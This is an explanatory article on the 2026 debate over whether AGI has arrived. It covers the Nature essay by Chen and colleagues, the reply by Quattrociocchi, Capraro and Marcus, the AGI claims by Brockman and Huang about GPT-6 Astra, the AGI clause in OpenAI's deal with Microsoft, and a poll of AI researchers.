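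Passing the test changed few people's minds about machine intelligence, partly because many researchers had already stopped treating it as a good measure long before. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford published a critique, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, in 1995. Their doubts gain support from ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from 1966, which fooled nearly a quarter of judges, not far below the 30 percent in Turing's forecast. By 2025, millions of people had also used chatbots and knew that a fluent one could still make elementary mistakes.

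Five minutes of small talk also doesn't test most of what people expect of AGI, such as managing a project for a month or learning an unfamiliar job. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence after some industry leaders declared that AGI had arrived, but interest in the five-minute test had faded so much by September 2026 that the paper could cite only results from earlier GPT models for it. A longer test with expert judges would be more informative, because they could ask the system to learn something new and check the next day whether it remembered.

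## The dispute of 2026 over whether AGI has arrived

GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test changed few minds, but in February 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego, cited it in the journal Nature as evidence that AGI already exists. Gary Marcus and two co-authors replied that the four had changed what the term means. In September the dispute spread to the technology industry after OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

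### The argument in Nature

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote the essay with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include machine learning, linguistics and AI policy. They start from a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Readers quote this definition in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Such a system must have breadth, meaning abilities in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each area.

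Much of the essay argues against requirements that individual people don't meet either. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, Chen and colleagues say that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think people can recognize clear cases without one, such as that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They set aside Yann LeCun's view that even humans lack general intelligence.

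Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behavior, as people do with one another. A teacher, for example, can't look inside a student's head, so she relies on conversation and on how the student solves problems. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three levels.

| Level | Evidence | Chen and colleagues' verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
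| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people reach it |

The top level looks closer than it did in February because OpenAI has since announced that one of its models solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet formally accepted the proof.

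Chen and colleagues say we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. That is true, but an olympiad medal is stronger evidence of a person's other abilities than of a machine's. Chen and colleagues' definition requires the ability to do *almost all* human cognitive tasks, so they need evidence about the ones that tests usually leave out, such as learning from weeks of experience.

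### Agency, bodies and learning

One of the objections the essay answers is that language models act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when people consulted it. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought they had dismissed the objection too quickly. He suggested that a *general* intelligence may have to be able to form new goals when its situation changes, even if a narrower kind does not.

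Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would consider an alien intelligent if they knew it only from its radio messages, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. The commenter Daniel Story noted that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it refers to tasks humans can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition.

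Critics also say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. The essay answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. This is a good reply if intelligence means skill. But Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, and by that definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

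Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to inferring intelligence from behavior. In principle, a table that listed a reply to every possible message could hold a conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. For 20-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would need up to 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that such a table is too big to build but says it still proves that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent. He is right about that, but the example gives us little reason to distrust good answers as evidence of intelligence, because no real system could work that way.

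His comparison with fruit is more useful. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but she would need to look more closely if she knew many people were making convincing imitations. Developers train language models on human writing, so a humanlike answer from a model is weaker evidence of a humanlike mind than the same answer from a person.

### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

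Nature published a short response to the essay, and Marcus posted a longer version on his blog. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues replaced that meaning with success on tests. They also argue that success on tests is poor evidence of the original kind of intelligence.

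The history is less one-sided than they suggest. Goertzel's definition supports them, because it requires a system to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was built. But they treat economic definitions of AGI as a recent change, although Mark Gubrud's original 1997 definition was about whether a machine could replace people in industrial and military operations. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), makes the narrower complaint that the essay moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing.

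Their evidence about tests is stronger. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark questions or on artificial data that closely resembles them. In medical studies from 2025, models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, which suggests they hadn't been relying on it. Their answers also became unstable after small changes to the questions. In another 2025 study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often gave the same rating, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

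Quattrociocchi and colleagues use these results to argue that very different processes can produce similar behavior. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. The example works because the pigeons had only one skill. Defenders of language models can point to much more behavior, including writing software and proving theorems.

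The reply's weakest part is its economic evidence. It cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of output for a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. That is a forecast of AI's effects on the whole economy, which could be small even if AI were very capable, because adoption could be slow. The reply's studies of which work tasks AI can do date from 2023, long before Astra. Chen and colleagues also argue that profitability is a possible result of intelligence rather than part of it.

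### Disagreements about facts and about words

The two sides disagree partly about facts, including how well models handle tasks unlike those in their training data and whether they can detect weak evidence. Researchers can investigate both with new, private questions. If a current model did as well on these as on familiar ones, and was less confident when it was more likely to be wrong, Marcus and his co-authors would lose much of their case. Poor results would require Chen and colleagues to explain why broad success on older tests had not predicted success on new ones.

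The two sides could also agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Suppose both accept that Astra can solve olympiad problems, that it works only when someone gives it a task, and that it needs written notes to remember a client. Chen and colleagues could still call it generally intelligent, because they don't require autonomy or humanlike learning, while their critics could still reject that description. No experiment would settle this disagreement, because it is about what the term requires.

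The question of how models work "inside" is partly about what they can do and partly about what the word "intelligent" means. If pattern-matching makes a model fail on unfamiliar problems, testers should be able to find those failures. If the model never failed and critics still said it wasn't intelligent because of how it worked, they would be disagreeing only about the word.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) tests a single claim that AGI has arrived against several kinds of definition, and shows how much the answer depends on which kind is used.

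| Kind of definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can support it, if the choice of tasks is favorable |
| Economic | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labor broadly |
| Levels of ability | Places the systems it has evaluated below "competent AGI" |
| Match with human cognitive abilities | Does not support it |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | Does not support it |
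| Deflationary | Rejects the yes-or-no question |

The paper also considers the objection that the stricter definitions set the wrong standard. If a system can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it may seem unreasonable to deny that it is AGI because it lacks a human kind of memory. The paper takes this objection seriously but says that anyone who makes it should do so openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

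### What Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang meant

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI".

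Brockman did not define AGI precisely. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he said AGI had come in pieces instead of one big moment, and he gave special importance to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

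The interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, not whether its memories are stored inside the model or in a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the notes only hide a weak memory, so they and Brockman could disagree about whether the same assistant can remember anything.

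OpenAI's charter defined AGI more specifically, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. Astra's score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, the test of office workflows, is also far too low to show that it meets this definition.

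On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" but did not define the term. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data center where OpenAI trained Astra. Nvidia supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim.

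Huang had also said in March that AGI had arrived. TechSpot (2026) reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he at the time defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Roytburg that this would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, had built such a business.

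Even that would be weak evidence of general ability. If a million people each asked an agent to start a company, and each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a $1 billion business, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent. One success would be enough for the agent to meet Huang's definition, even if every other attempt failed. The standard is also far above ordinary human ability, since very few people have created a company worth that much.

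### Critics of the September claims

ARC Prize, whose benchmark provided Astra's most striking result, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", though it called the model "meaningful progress" toward generalization, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. This was consistent with its earlier position. Astra had learned to play unfamiliar games efficiently, but those games don't test whether it can write a good legal brief or look after a client for a year.

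Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the magazine he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, and such failures would show that Astra hasn't matched all human abilities. They wouldn't show that it falls short of every definition of AGI, because the definitions from Chen and colleagues and OpenAI's charter both allow exceptions.

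Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. An AI that completed at least eight would provide strong evidence of generality. According to Roytburg, the tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

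The consulting firm Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then turned to harder tasks. The criticism is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could write, but not for the video game, which many teenagers could master in an afternoon. But Marcus and Brundage published their list before Astra existed, so they did not invent it to exclude that model.

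Goertzel, who helped bring the term AGI into use, told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Matching an AI researcher on the tasks he gives it would be a remarkable result by many human-based definitions. But Goertzel would have chosen those tasks, and they may not have included work he thinks requires creativity.

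The economist Basil Halperin suggested looking at interest rates. If investors expected AI to make people much richer, people would have less reason to save and companies would want to borrow more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, but Roytburg reports that Astra added little. Halperin also cites a study which found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

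This is reasonable evidence that investors do not expect an imminent economic transformation. It is much weaker evidence of what Astra can do, because investors might think companies will be slow to use even a very capable system.

### Comparing Astra with published tests

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold for AGI, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. The tests it lists include the Turing test, Wozniak's coffee test, the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the machine's design, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do jobs people are paid to do.

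Astra had recent scores on several relevant benchmarks, including 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. But nobody had directly tested it on some other proposed abilities. For both the Lovelace Test and the Turing test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped formalize and verify it. If one model can prove theorems and another can run an office, that doesn't show that either can do both. A company may not care, since it can buy both, but anyone who claims that Astra is AGI has to show what Astra itself can do.

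### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

For several years, a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable systems. OpenAI used to say on its website that its board would decide when that had happened, and that Microsoft's license covered only technology from before that point. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to insist on a demanding test, such as the $100 billion in profits that reportedly appeared in their agreement.

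The companies weakened the clause in October 2025. They announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Revenue-sharing payments would still end if the panel verified a declaration. Tech Trenches reported that another revision in April 2026 made those payments independent of technological progress.

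Five months later, Brockman could say that AGI had arrived without starting a contract dispute. When a reporter asked whether Astra was AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports, though he also said it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term but thought it still mattered to OpenAI, which needs to raise money and is preparing to go public.

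### Researchers' opinions on whether AGI exists

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, only 22.3 percent of AI researchers said that AGI already existed, even though the poll's definition set a fairly low standard. It required AI to match a well-trained person at "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, not at almost all of them.

Only 103 people took part, so 22.3 percent is 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, the true share could be from 15 to 31 percent. The respondents worked in many areas of AI, and the poll included people who had contributed only to preprints, which are papers that other researchers have not yet reviewed. About 44 percent were from Europe and 21 percent from North America, so the results may not represent researchers at the leading American companies.

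Playtech reports that 52.4 percent of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 percent thought they might be. These answers suggest that most respondents who said no thought AGI would take more than a slightly better version of Astra. But the poll doesn't show which ability they thought was missing, so someone who wanted better memory and someone who wanted a robot body could have given the same answer.
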